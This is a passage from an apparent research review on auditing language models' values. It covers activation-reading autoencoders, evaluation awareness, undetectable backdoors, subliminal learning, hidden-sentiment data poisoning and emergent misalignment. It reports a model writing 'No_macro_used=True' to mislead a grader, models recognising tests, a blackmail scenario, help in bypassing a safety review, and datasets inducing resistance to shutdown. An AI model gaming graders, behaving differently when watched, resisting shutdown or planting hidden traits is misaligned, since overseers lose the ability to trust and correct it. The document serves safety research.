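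The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation. The activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent one word in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, estimates the activation from those passages without seeing the original text.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the estimate, the error is the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstruction loss is the average of this error over many activations, and training adjusts both models to reduce it. The reconstructor learns from pairs of descriptions and original activations. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by giving a description a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's estimate is to the original activation.

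To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction loss ÷ loss from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gave a loss of 0.5 and the descriptions reduced it to 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

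An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it is given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began with a round of ordinary training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover activations from the lists. This alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to this style so that people could still read its text. But Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking shaped the descriptions from the start, and the researchers accept that this introduced biases they cannot identify.

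The method has produced readings that a transcript alone would not provide. During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead it, although the model had written nothing about a grader or misleading one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports similar cases from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in which neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

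### Why accurate reconstruction does not guarantee truthful text

The reconstruction loss compares two lists of numbers without checking whether the verbalizer's words are true. The verbalizer could reduce the loss by quoting the original text or by writing in a code that only the reconstructor can interpret.

Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two parts: the activation appears around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. An auditor cares about the second part, but it is scored only by where its wording moves the reconstructor's estimate, so a false motive in similar words could score just as well.

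In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues checked descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models against the source texts. The texts contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the autoencoder. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis and two other invented names. Yet the descriptions also carried a lot of correct information. A model given only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

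Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. Both teams checked claims against the source text, which doesn't show what a model is planning. A correct claim about a plan could therefore count as unsupported, and a false one would be hard to detect.

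In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much reconstruction depends on individual claims by replacing each one with a false alternative. In descriptions from one released autoencoder, reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of specific claims. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive, but reconstruction seems to rely mainly on the gist. In small artificial settings where the facts were known, Dingeto also found that verbalizers and reconstructors came to use false words as private signals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that it relied on the ordinary meaning of the text.

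Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method. In their checks, claims were more often true when they were general or recurred at several neighboring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final round of training in which a judge rewarded true statements about the text and penalized false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge can check claims about the text, like whether it names a king, but not claims about the model's motives, such as an aim to deceive a grader.

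### Measuring evaluation awareness

Internal readings are most directly relevant to behavioral audits when they concern evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In a transcript published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and didn't mention in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

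To measure how common this is, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description at each one. A grading model checked the descriptions for references to being tested, not counting mentions of an exam-like format. The researchers counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one of the 50 descriptions contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them. A separate grader looked for awareness in the model's own words.

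The researchers applied both measures to 16 evaluations, 7 of alignment and 9 of capabilities. On 10 of them, the activation measure detected awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail test. For comparison, the activation measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

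Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers therefore changed three conditions that should affect such a belief and checked whether the measure moved as expected:

| Manipulation | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against real use | Compared evaluation transcripts with transcripts from users | The measure found awareness more often in the evaluations |
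| Steering | Added or subtracted a pattern of activations linked to being tested | Awareness rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations |
| Realism | Reworded prompts to resemble ordinary requests, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory | Awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise |

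The researchers warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The score depends partly on how many tokens they sample. If each description had an independent 1% chance of showing awareness, 39% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens and 63% with 100. In the blackmail test, the measure detected less awareness than the model voiced. The model's stated suspicion took up little of a long response, so randomly sampled tokens often missed it, and even descriptions of neighboring tokens showed no sign of it. The researchers therefore recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

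Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, presents this work as a way of understanding what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld object that the three manipulations show only that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. That could be a belief about being tested, or a response to artificial wording or a benchmark's format. The steering result makes the format a less likely explanation, because the researchers derived the pattern by comparing two matched prompts, only one of which described the model as being tested. But a model can represent the idea of a test without believing that it is in one.

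A simpler approach would be to ask the model afterwards whether it thought the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this might work, but the question could prompt the model to reconsider the conversation and notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model might lie.

### How recognition weakens a clean test result

These results mean that auditors can't treat a model's failure to mention testing as evidence that it took the situation to be real. How much this weakens an audit that found no problems depends on how often the model recognizes tests and whether it behaves differently when it does.

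Suppose an auditor is weighing two hypotheses about a model. One is that it shares its developer's values and always behaves well. The other is that it behaves well whenever it recognizes a test but misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise. The model then passes 20 independent tests.

| Chance that the model recognizes each test | Chance that the test-dependent model passes all 20 | How strongly the clean record favors shared values |
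|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8^20, or about 1.2% | About 87 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.9^20, or about 12% | About 8 to 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

In the last case, the clean record is no evidence either way, and more tests of the same kind would not help. The auditor would need tests the model doesn't recognize, or evidence from another source.

A model may also recognize a test without changing its behavior. Researchers can check whether recognition mattered by repeating the test while suppressing the activations linked to being tested. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behavior probably depended on recognizing the test. Bad behavior in a test is harder to dismiss, since the model misbehaved even though it may have suspected that someone was watching. But a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may do things it wouldn't do if it thought the scenario was real.

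A low awareness score makes a clean result somewhat more credible. It can't prove that the model mistook the test for a real situation, because the measure missed suspicion that Opus 4.6 had expressed in words.

### What a reading can miss

An internal audit's result can depend on which layer the auditor reads. Bazzani and Mossing tried their autoencoder on small models that each kept a secret word. They had trained it on activations from layer 24, but for six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", it revealed the secret more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer. Finding nothing at one layer is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find. An autoencoder that took in many layers at once did better on these six words.

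Longer training doesn't necessarily help an auditor either. As training went on, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique the model used to solve a math problem. Information useful to an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, in which case training doesn't reward keeping it.

An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors have to sample activations from these transcripts, and they can miss a brief internal sign just as they can miss a rare behavior.

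Reading a model's activations sometimes helps only because the model making the inference is weak. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to infer things such as an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Its activations evidently contained information that it could not report when asked. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source. An auditor with a strong model should therefore first check what that model can infer from the transcript.

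### From representing a concept to valuing it

A model has to represent many things that it doesn't favor. To summarize or rebut a speech praising a government, for example, it has to represent the praise. If a description of its activations mentions loyalty to the state, this may reflect the speech, the model's guess about its reader, or the model's own disposition. To count as evidence of a value, the description should help predict what the model will favor in other situations.

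Changing a representation and watching what the model does gives stronger evidence than reading the representation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of an activation where the model represented the reward. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then became much more likely to give an odd number.

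This shows that the representation affected the choice. Šekrst and Geld argue that it does not show what the representation was, because the edit may have worked like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The original behavior also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model. A stable preference for reward would have to show up in many tasks, and this experiment covers only one.

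In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading activations helps predict behavior in changed situations. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behavior and edited the prompts until it found a cause. In one case, a model had helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review, and the investigator traced this to a system prompt line telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". The researchers then gave another model the original transcript and a proposed edit, and had it predict whether the edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. That model could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

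None of these tools improved its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that mattered, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. The same kinds of tools had done well on test models with implanted traits. The researchers think they did well there because narrow training makes those models represent things that appear nowhere in the prompt, which an auditor can easily spot. In ordinary behavior, the cause is often in the prompt, alongside many things that don't matter.

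This seriously limits audits of values, which have to predict what a model will do when the questions, users and instructions change. The study excluded interventions on activations because those would come close to running the experiment itself. The tools may therefore be more useful for suggesting what to change than for predicting the result, though even for that their advantage is uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used their autoencoder to explain a behavior in four cases. Karvonen and colleagues gave older Claude models only a description of each behavior, and in at least 60% of attempts on each case, the models guessed the reported cause within three tries.

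### Behavior that nobody can find efficiently

Practical inspection may be unable to detect some implanted behavior. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that someone who trains a model can plant a behavior that only secretly altered inputs will trigger. For some kinds of model, no efficient method can tell the altered model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems of the kind used in cryptography are hard to solve, and the full-access result is for networks much simpler than today's language models.

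The theorem concerns a trainer who deliberately hides a behavior, so it gives no reason to think that unexamined defaults are equally hard to find. But if its assumptions hold, access to the weights can't guarantee in general that an auditor will find everything a developer put there. Publishing the training data wouldn't solve the problem in these cases either, because the trainer can use the stated data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training.

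## Why harmless-looking training data can teach unexpected values

Training data can mislead a careful reader even if nobody has tampered with it, whereas planting an undetectable backdoor requires a trainer who intends to deceive. A model may come to favor a person, a party or a government after training on a dataset that contains nothing favoring one. In some experiments, even readers who knew what to look for could not find the cause in the text.

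### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, after filtering out whatever they don't want the new model to learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can survive this filtering and pass to the new model through data that does not mention it. They named this effect subliminal learning.

In the main experiment, researchers created a "teacher" by using a system prompt to instruct a model to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, with answers such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers used a filter to discard every answer that broke a strict format, so only numbers remained. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on these numbers and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

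The researchers repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the version published that April, students named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. Both groups trained on numbers, so the difference comes from the teacher's preference and not from any effect that fine-tuning on numbers might have by itself.

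More serious traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. Some teachers were misaligned, meaning they acted against their developers' or users' intentions, for example by giving harmful advice. Their students became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also appeared when teachers wrote code or worked through math problems. In the math experiment, the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless, but the student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

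Cloud and colleagues then tried to detect the traits by reading the data. They asked language models to classify it, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether the model would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student built on the same model, but not one built on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. The numbers therefore don't seem to contain a coded message about owls that any sufficiently clever reader could work out. Someone reading the file can't tell what it will teach without also knowing which model will train on it.

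### Why imitation pulls a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains why harmless-looking training data can teach unexpected values. Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with identical weights, and further training then changes the teacher. If the student takes one sufficiently small training step toward imitating the teacher's output, that step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was.

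A model with only two weights shows why. Its output is w · x, which means multiplying each weight by the matching number in the input and adding the results. Training has changed the teacher's weights by d = (1, 0.5), while the student still has the original weights. Both now receive the input x = (1, 2), which has nothing to do with the teacher's training. The teacher's output is higher than the student's by

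d · x = (1 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 2

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. To reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, it moves the student's weights in the direction

(d · x)x = 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4)

The inner product of this movement with d measures how far the student is heading the way the teacher went:

(2 × 1) + (4 × 0.5) = 4 = (d · x)²

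Because a square is never negative, any input moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, unless d · x is 0, in which case the student doesn't move.

The step has to be small. A tenth of the full step changes the student's weights by (0.2, 0.4) and reduces the distance to the teacher from about 1.12 to 0.81. The full step would overshoot and leave the student about 3.6 away.

One step also doesn't make the student agree with the teacher on every input. On the input (1, −1), the teacher's training raised its output by 0.5, but the student's small step lowers its own by 0.2. Imitating the teacher on a second input that isn't a multiple of the first would correct this, because a student with two weights that matches the teacher exactly on both inputs must have the teacher's weights.

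The guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights than the teacher. The gap between their outputs then reflects the different starting points as well as the teacher's trait, so training the student to close it may move the student in any direction.

For a large network, the same algebra holds approximately near the starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first step and gives no guarantee about later ones if the teacher has moved far away. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined the later steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The student was trained only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified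 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

In 78% of the training steps, the student moved very slightly toward recognizing digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. Many small changes in the same direction had evidently added up to a skill.

Language models are much larger, and researchers still disagree about what information the number lists carry. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns the same shift. When they removed this direction from a teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. In one model, preferences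 for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and adding the corresponding shift directly to the model's activations did not produce them either.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting point, but can happen without one. The study used small teacher and student models that differed in initial weights, training data order, corpus, size or architecture, and found some transfer in every case. When the same Pythia model served as teacher and student, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and data order differed, 19% of students beat every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

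Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared at the same frequencies. These fake lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments, by contrast, shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). A statistical test might therefore detect something odd about some of these datasets, but a table of number frequencies probably wouldn't lead anyone to predict that a model trained on the data will like elephants.

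### Hidden sentiments in ordinary answers

Real post-training data consists mostly of questions and answers, often written by a model from a different family than the one being trained. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hidden sentiment can pass under these conditions too. Its datasets contained short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, such as a three-word explanation of what an API is. Each dataset covertly carried a favorable sentiment toward Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

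To measure the effect, the researchers asked each trained model 50 differently worded questions about its favorite thing in a category and counted how often it named the target. Nearly every pairing of one of the two teachers with one of the four students produced a clear increase. An exception was that GPT-4.1, as a teacher, could not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset.

Someone who knew exactly which sentiment a dataset carried would still not have known how strongly a given model would absorb it. In three further student models, training on the Reagan dataset led Gemma 4 to name Reagan 6% of the time, Llama 3.1 74% and Qwen3 96%. The Catholicism dataset produced rates of 38%, 40% and 12%, respectively. Control models trained on clean data scored 0% throughout.

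The sentiment also survived 11 defenses that work on the data, though that count seems to include a baseline that randomly deleted a tenth of the examples. For one defense, the researchers told a language model what the target was, how the attack worked and what to look for. It flagged fewer than 6% of the examples in each of the four datasets, and models trained on the rest still acquired the sentiment. The same filter had caught every harmful example in two older kinds of poisoned data, so the failure wasn't simply due to a weak filter.

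Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the effect more than random deletion did, though not consistently. GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan 24% of the time after paraphrasing, compared with 78% after random deletion, but its rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

Because the sentiment transfers between model families, it probably depends on the wording of the answers and not on quirks of one model's weights. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all models learn similar associations between phrases and, for example, a country. The filter removed only a few examples from the pro-UK dataset, including a party checklist with "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". If this explanation is right, a better reader might eventually find the signal, which seems much less likely with number lists.

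Tests of the finished models sometimes succeeded where filtering had failed. When the researchers questioned the pro-Reagan models directly, with prompts like "What's your favourite thing?", a judge flagged the models as suspicious in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged a clean model in 30%. Petri, the automated auditor, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. The researchers then built models that favored Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and direct questioning was much less effective on these. As with the rare dispositions discussed earlier, an auditor would have to guess the trigger.

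### Emergent misalignment

A reader can sometimes see what is wrong with a dataset but underestimate how much it will change the model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and offered harmful advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%.

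Two control experiments help explain the result. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Since the answers in the second control were identical to those in the main experiment, the flaws can't have caused the misalignment by themselves. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent the examples imply, which appears malicious when an assistant slips flaws into an unsuspecting user's program but helpful when a teacher has asked for them.

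A disclosure that contained only the assistant's answers would therefore make the two datasets look the same, although one produces a model that praises Nazis and the other seems not to. An investigator also needs the users' requests to tell them apart.

The classroom framing protected models less than it first appeared to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained this way and confirmed that they behaved well on the standard questions. But when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the training data, by mentioning the preparation of class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3% of the time.

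Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar result. In one experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. An auditor with only the finished model would have little reason to ask about fishing. Someone who had read the recipes would know to try it, though they could not have predicted from the data how badly the model would behave.

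It is still unclear how common emergent misalignment is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt on 12 open-weight models that found consistent misalignment in only two, both among the largest. The measured rate also depends on how outputs are scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes work in which changing the judge or the threshold substantially changed the scores for the same outputs. It also notes that the competing explanations of emergent misalignment have not been tested against one another.

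### Defensible answers with political side effects

Insecure code is visibly faulty, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used data that a moderator would have no reason to reject. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had a model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose and did not mention parties or politicians. Every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

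GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on the right-leaning answers moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and those fine-tuned on the left-leaning answers moved to the left. Datasets that a business might use, such as 62 practical questions about finance or 50 about workplace policy, had similar effects. Even models trained to recommend country music, or to recommend pop and hip-hop, shifted politically.

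Some of the change was a loss of restraint rather than a political shift. Training on right-leaning economics raised the model's average extremity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that probed for hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that probed for hard-left views.

The researchers compared fine-tuning with showing the original model five of the training examples in its prompt. The examples shifted the model's answers in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but much less. Someone with access to the data could therefore have used this quick test to learn which way fine-tuning would shift the answers, but not how far.

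A company could produce such a slant without intending it. Suppose a bank fine-tunes its assistant to explain finance from a free-market perspective, and afterward the assistant also tends to express certain views about prisons, which nobody at the bank chose or examined. A review that checked each answer in the training data for accuracy would approve them all.

### How well readers predict side effects

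Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets like these, which they had built by hand or discovered by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. Its system looked for small datasets, each with about 150 requests and answers, that met three conditions: fine-tuning on the dataset made a chosen behavior more common, the text read like ordinary post-training data, and a reader would not expect it to produce that behavior.

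The search covered eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and preferring academia. It produced 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 of them still had the intended effect when a stronger judge scored the results. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

Unlike the number lists, most of these datasets affect many models. The researchers found them by training one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and then tried each dataset on five other models from two families. Seventy-two percent of the datasets had a measurable effect on all five.

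To test whether experts could foresee the effects, Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 of the datasets. After excluding participants who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 people. Each prediction was a choice among the eight behaviors. Ye and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI.

| Who predicted | Chose a behavior the dataset causes | Chose the behavior the search had targeted |
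|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Random guessing does so well in the middle column because most datasets cause several of the eight behaviors. For the same reason, the 86% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's insight. When the model missed the targeted behavior, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the test cause. Giving that answer every time would have scored 67%, higher than the human experts. The right-hand column measures insight better. There, the model did far better than chance but still missed 43% of the targets.

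The experts spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, so a slower reading might have helped them. A reader also wouldn't normally have a list of eight behaviors to choose from. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to make four guesses of its own for each dataset, a judge found that none matched the target for 19% of the whole collection.

The search selected for datasets that would fool a reader, so these numbers don't measure how predictable ordinary training data is. They show that such datasets are plentiful and that a strong model can learn more from reading one than an expert can in a few minutes, which gives some hope for methods that forecast side effects before training. The effects that are hardest to predict also seem to be less general. Of the datasets whose effect the auditing models predicted correctly, 84% worked on all five other models, compared with 53% of those that every auditing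 model got wrong.

### What knowing the data's origin would add

People who favor disclosure can reply that many of these effects are brittle. The animals a student learns to like vary from model to model. Blank and colleagues got subliminal learning when they trained a small add-on to the model but not when they trained all of its weights, although Tang and colleagues later got it by training all the weights of a small model. The sentiments in *Phantom Transfer* weakened as the share of clean examples grew. Ye and colleagues report that the effects of their datasets are often modest and that some do not recur when they repeat the training.

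Researchers also designed most of these datasets to produce an effect that a reader would miss, but such effects do occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which became known only after the model's release. No study here measures how often ordinary data has such effects.

Developers could also disclose the prompts used to generate the training text. In the owl experiment, the teacher's system prompt told it to love owls. Anyone who had read that line would have known to test for a preference for owls, which the thousands of number lists did not reveal. Similarly, Graham and colleagues generated their right-leaning answers with a prompt that described an economist who emphasizes market efficiency. That prompt shows the slant much more clearly than the answers' academic prose does.

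This is an argument for disclosing the data's provenance (where it came from and how it was made) as well as its content. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the 2026 version of the subliminal learning study, concludes in its summary that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and data as well as behavior. Disclosing which model wrote the data is especially useful. If that teacher model shares a base model with the student, traits could pass between them invisibly, and an investigator can audit the teacher for traits to look for in the student. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that the traits a student acquired depended on both the model that generated its data and the prompts that model received, so a useful record would include both.

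The training-data record may have to go back further than one model. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that expressed a preference for an animal, and varied where in each document the statement appeared. Teachers whose documents opened with the statement developed about as strong a preference as those whose documents ended with it, but they passed on much less of it. An audit of the teachers would have found little difference between them. To find one, an investigator would have needed the teachers' own training data and would have had to know that the statement's position matters.

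Provenance also can't show how much a piece of data influenced the model. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, points out that two training examples with identical origins may have very different effects. To measure a dataset's effect, someone has to train a model without it and compare the results. Provenance records also depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. *Phantom Transfer* concerns an attacker who hides a sentiment in a dataset and supplies it to a developer, and such an attacker can lie about which model wrote the data.

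## Predicting a model's values from its training data

The surest way to find out what a dataset teaches a model is to train the model on it and test the result. Doing this for every dataset takes a lot of compute, and doing it for every example is impossible in practice, so researchers have developed estimates that need less compute. Some methods predict how a dataset will change a model. Others, known as training data attribution, estimate which examples produced a trait the model already has.

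Most of these methods run the data through a model instead of having someone read it. Goodfire, a company that develops such methods, argues that a language model reading a dataset can only guess what another model will learn from it, whereas researchers can measure this directly from the other model's activations.

### Simulating the effect of training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast a dataset's side effects without changing any weights. They needed the dataset, the model before training, and questions that would reveal the behavior of interest. They ran each training example through the model, recorded the activations at its last token, and averaged them over the dataset. This gave one average, h, for each layer. They then asked the untrained model the test questions while adding a multiple of h to its activations:

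changed activations = ordinary activations + α × h

The number α sets the strength of the simulated training. If the altered model names pandas as its favorite animal more often than before, the method predicts that training on the dataset will have a similar effect.

Most of the test datasets came from research on subliminal learning and related effects, so their text appeared unrelated to the preference they taught. For Qwen3-14B, the rates at which the model named each target were:

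| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing in any of the four datasets. The simulation predicted the right direction for every dataset except New York, but it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan. Training on ordinary data also made the model almost stop naming New York, so that drop probably had little to do with the hidden preference.

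The forecasts took roughly a fifth of the computing time that training did. But their size depends on α, and Wang and colleagues reported the best result from a range of values. On one set of harmless instructions, increasing α from 1 to 2 raised the forecast rate of unsafe answers from 46.9% to 52.1%, while the actual rate after training was 44.9%. The baseline, GPT-4o, is also an old model, and a current one would be harder to beat.

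The method also requires an investigator to know which question to ask, as a behavioral audit does. In the biased datasets, every example carried the bias. Wang and colleagues expect the task to be harder when biased examples are mixed with normal ones, as they would be in most real data.

### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used the contrast between preferred and rejected answers to look for side effects without deciding in advance what to test. They studied the preference pairs in Dolci, the public post-training data for Olmo 3. Their tools were a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which they had already trained on Dolci's example answers, and a sparse autoencoder that broke the copy's activations into concepts.

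They first grouped concepts that tend to appear together, such as those involved in refusing a request. They then sorted the pairs by the concepts found in either answer, so that pairs on similar subjects ended up together whichever answer was preferred. For each group of pairs and each group of concepts, they calculated:

Δ = average preferred-minus-rejected difference inside the group of pairs − average difference outside it

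The subtraction is needed because preferred answers may be longer and therefore contain more of nearly every concept. If the difference for refusal is −0.30 among pairs about dangerous requests and +0.05 elsewhere, then Δ is −0.35, which suggests that training will make the model less willing to refuse dangerous requests.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on the pairs and compared its answers to Dolci prompts before and after. The forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (an R² of 0.9). Another version of the method, which forecasts how answers to a particular kind of prompt will change, had an R² of 0.58. Many of the kinds of prompt it identified make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have much visible effect.

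The 0.9 applies to prompts from the same dataset, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts behavior on other prompts. But one forecast held up on outside tests. The method had found groups of pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after training, the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks. The same happened with four models of 7 to 70 billion weights. Dolci is a curated dataset for a general assistant, so the weaker refusals look like a default that nobody examined, and this method could have revealed it before training.

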